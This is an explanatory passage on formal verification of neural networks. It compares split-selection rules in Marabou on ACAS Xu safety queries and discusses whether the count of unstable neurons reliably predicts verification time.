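Swisa and Katz compared four rules for choosing splits in Marabou. Polarity picks neurons whose bounds are most evenly balanced around zero. BaBSR estimates how much a split would tighten the output bound, and pseudo-impact uses the effects of earlier splits. Their own rule is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, first to imitate existing rules and then by trial and error. The table shows results on 170 safety queries for the ACAS Xu networks, with a one-hour limit. Timeouts count as one hour in the mean.

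| Rule | Solved | Timeouts | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 147 | 23 | 693 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 25 | 776 |
| Polarity | 143 | 27 | 771 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 63 | 1,347 |

The queries and the verifier are the same in every row, so the rule for choosing splits is the only intended difference. The first three splits also followed the same rule, pseudo-impact, so the gap between 23 and 63 timeouts comes from choices deeper in the tree. On 2,970 robustness queries for one of these networks, timeouts ranged from 122 with the learned policy to 563 with pseudo-impact. The learned policy improved only slightly on the best existing rules, but a poor rule led to many more timeouts.

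The time for a single instance can change even more. In the lookahead experiments of Davis and colleagues, Marabou took 538 seconds on one NN4Sys instance with its usual splitting rule and 66 seconds with lookahead, including 7 seconds for the simulated splits. Lookahead also fixes the phases of some neurons, so the speedup may not come entirely from the order of splits. On an easy instance, the simulation raised the time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

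### If the influential share were constant

The unstable count could still rank instances correctly. If one unstable neuron in five were influential in every instance, an instance with 100 unstable neurons would have 20 influential ones and an instance with 60 would have 12. The count would put them in the right order, even though it overstates the size of both searches. If the share varied, the order could reverse. An instance with 100 unstable neurons, 10 of them influential, has at most 1,024 combinations that matter, while an instance with 60 unstable neurons, 30 of them influential, has up to about a billion.

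A constant share is plausible for networks with the same architecture and training method, tested at the same radius. Across the six MNIST networks that differed only in the weight on RS Loss, solve time fell steadily as the number of unstable neurons fell. A constant share is much less plausible across training methods, as the comparison of the ResNet with the 5×100 network suggests.

Nobody seems to have measured the share directly, although this would take little compute with the solution-aware score, which needs only one linear program per output to score every neuron. Hybrid MILP already uses a score threshold of 0.01 to decide whether borderline neurons get a binary variable. One could test the argument by counting the neurons above that threshold on a set of instances and comparing how well this count and U predict verification time.

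The choice of splitting rule could also change the ranking. In Davis and colleagues' MNIST experiments, BaBSR solved 183 of 500 problems on a network with 20 layers of 20 neurons, while pseudo-impact solved 130. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, pseudo-impact solved 405 and BaBSR solved 370. Changing the rule therefore makes some instances easier and others harder, so a ranking that fits one verifier may not fit another.

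Even on a single network, verification does not always get harder as the number of unstable neurons grows. Botoeva and colleagues ran Venus on 100 MNIST images at radii from 0.01 to 0.2. A larger radius can only add unstable neurons, but Venus was slowest at radii of 0.05 to 0.07. At larger radii, the network was no longer robust on many images, and the verifier only had to find a counterexample.

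The share can also vary within one image. For a CIFAR-10 image that Hybrid MILP verified on CNN-B-Adv, the partial MILPs took one second each on average. One output needed about 200 binary variables, far more than usual, and its MILP took 609 seconds. The unstable count was the same for every output, because all ten depend on the same hidden neurons with the same bounds.
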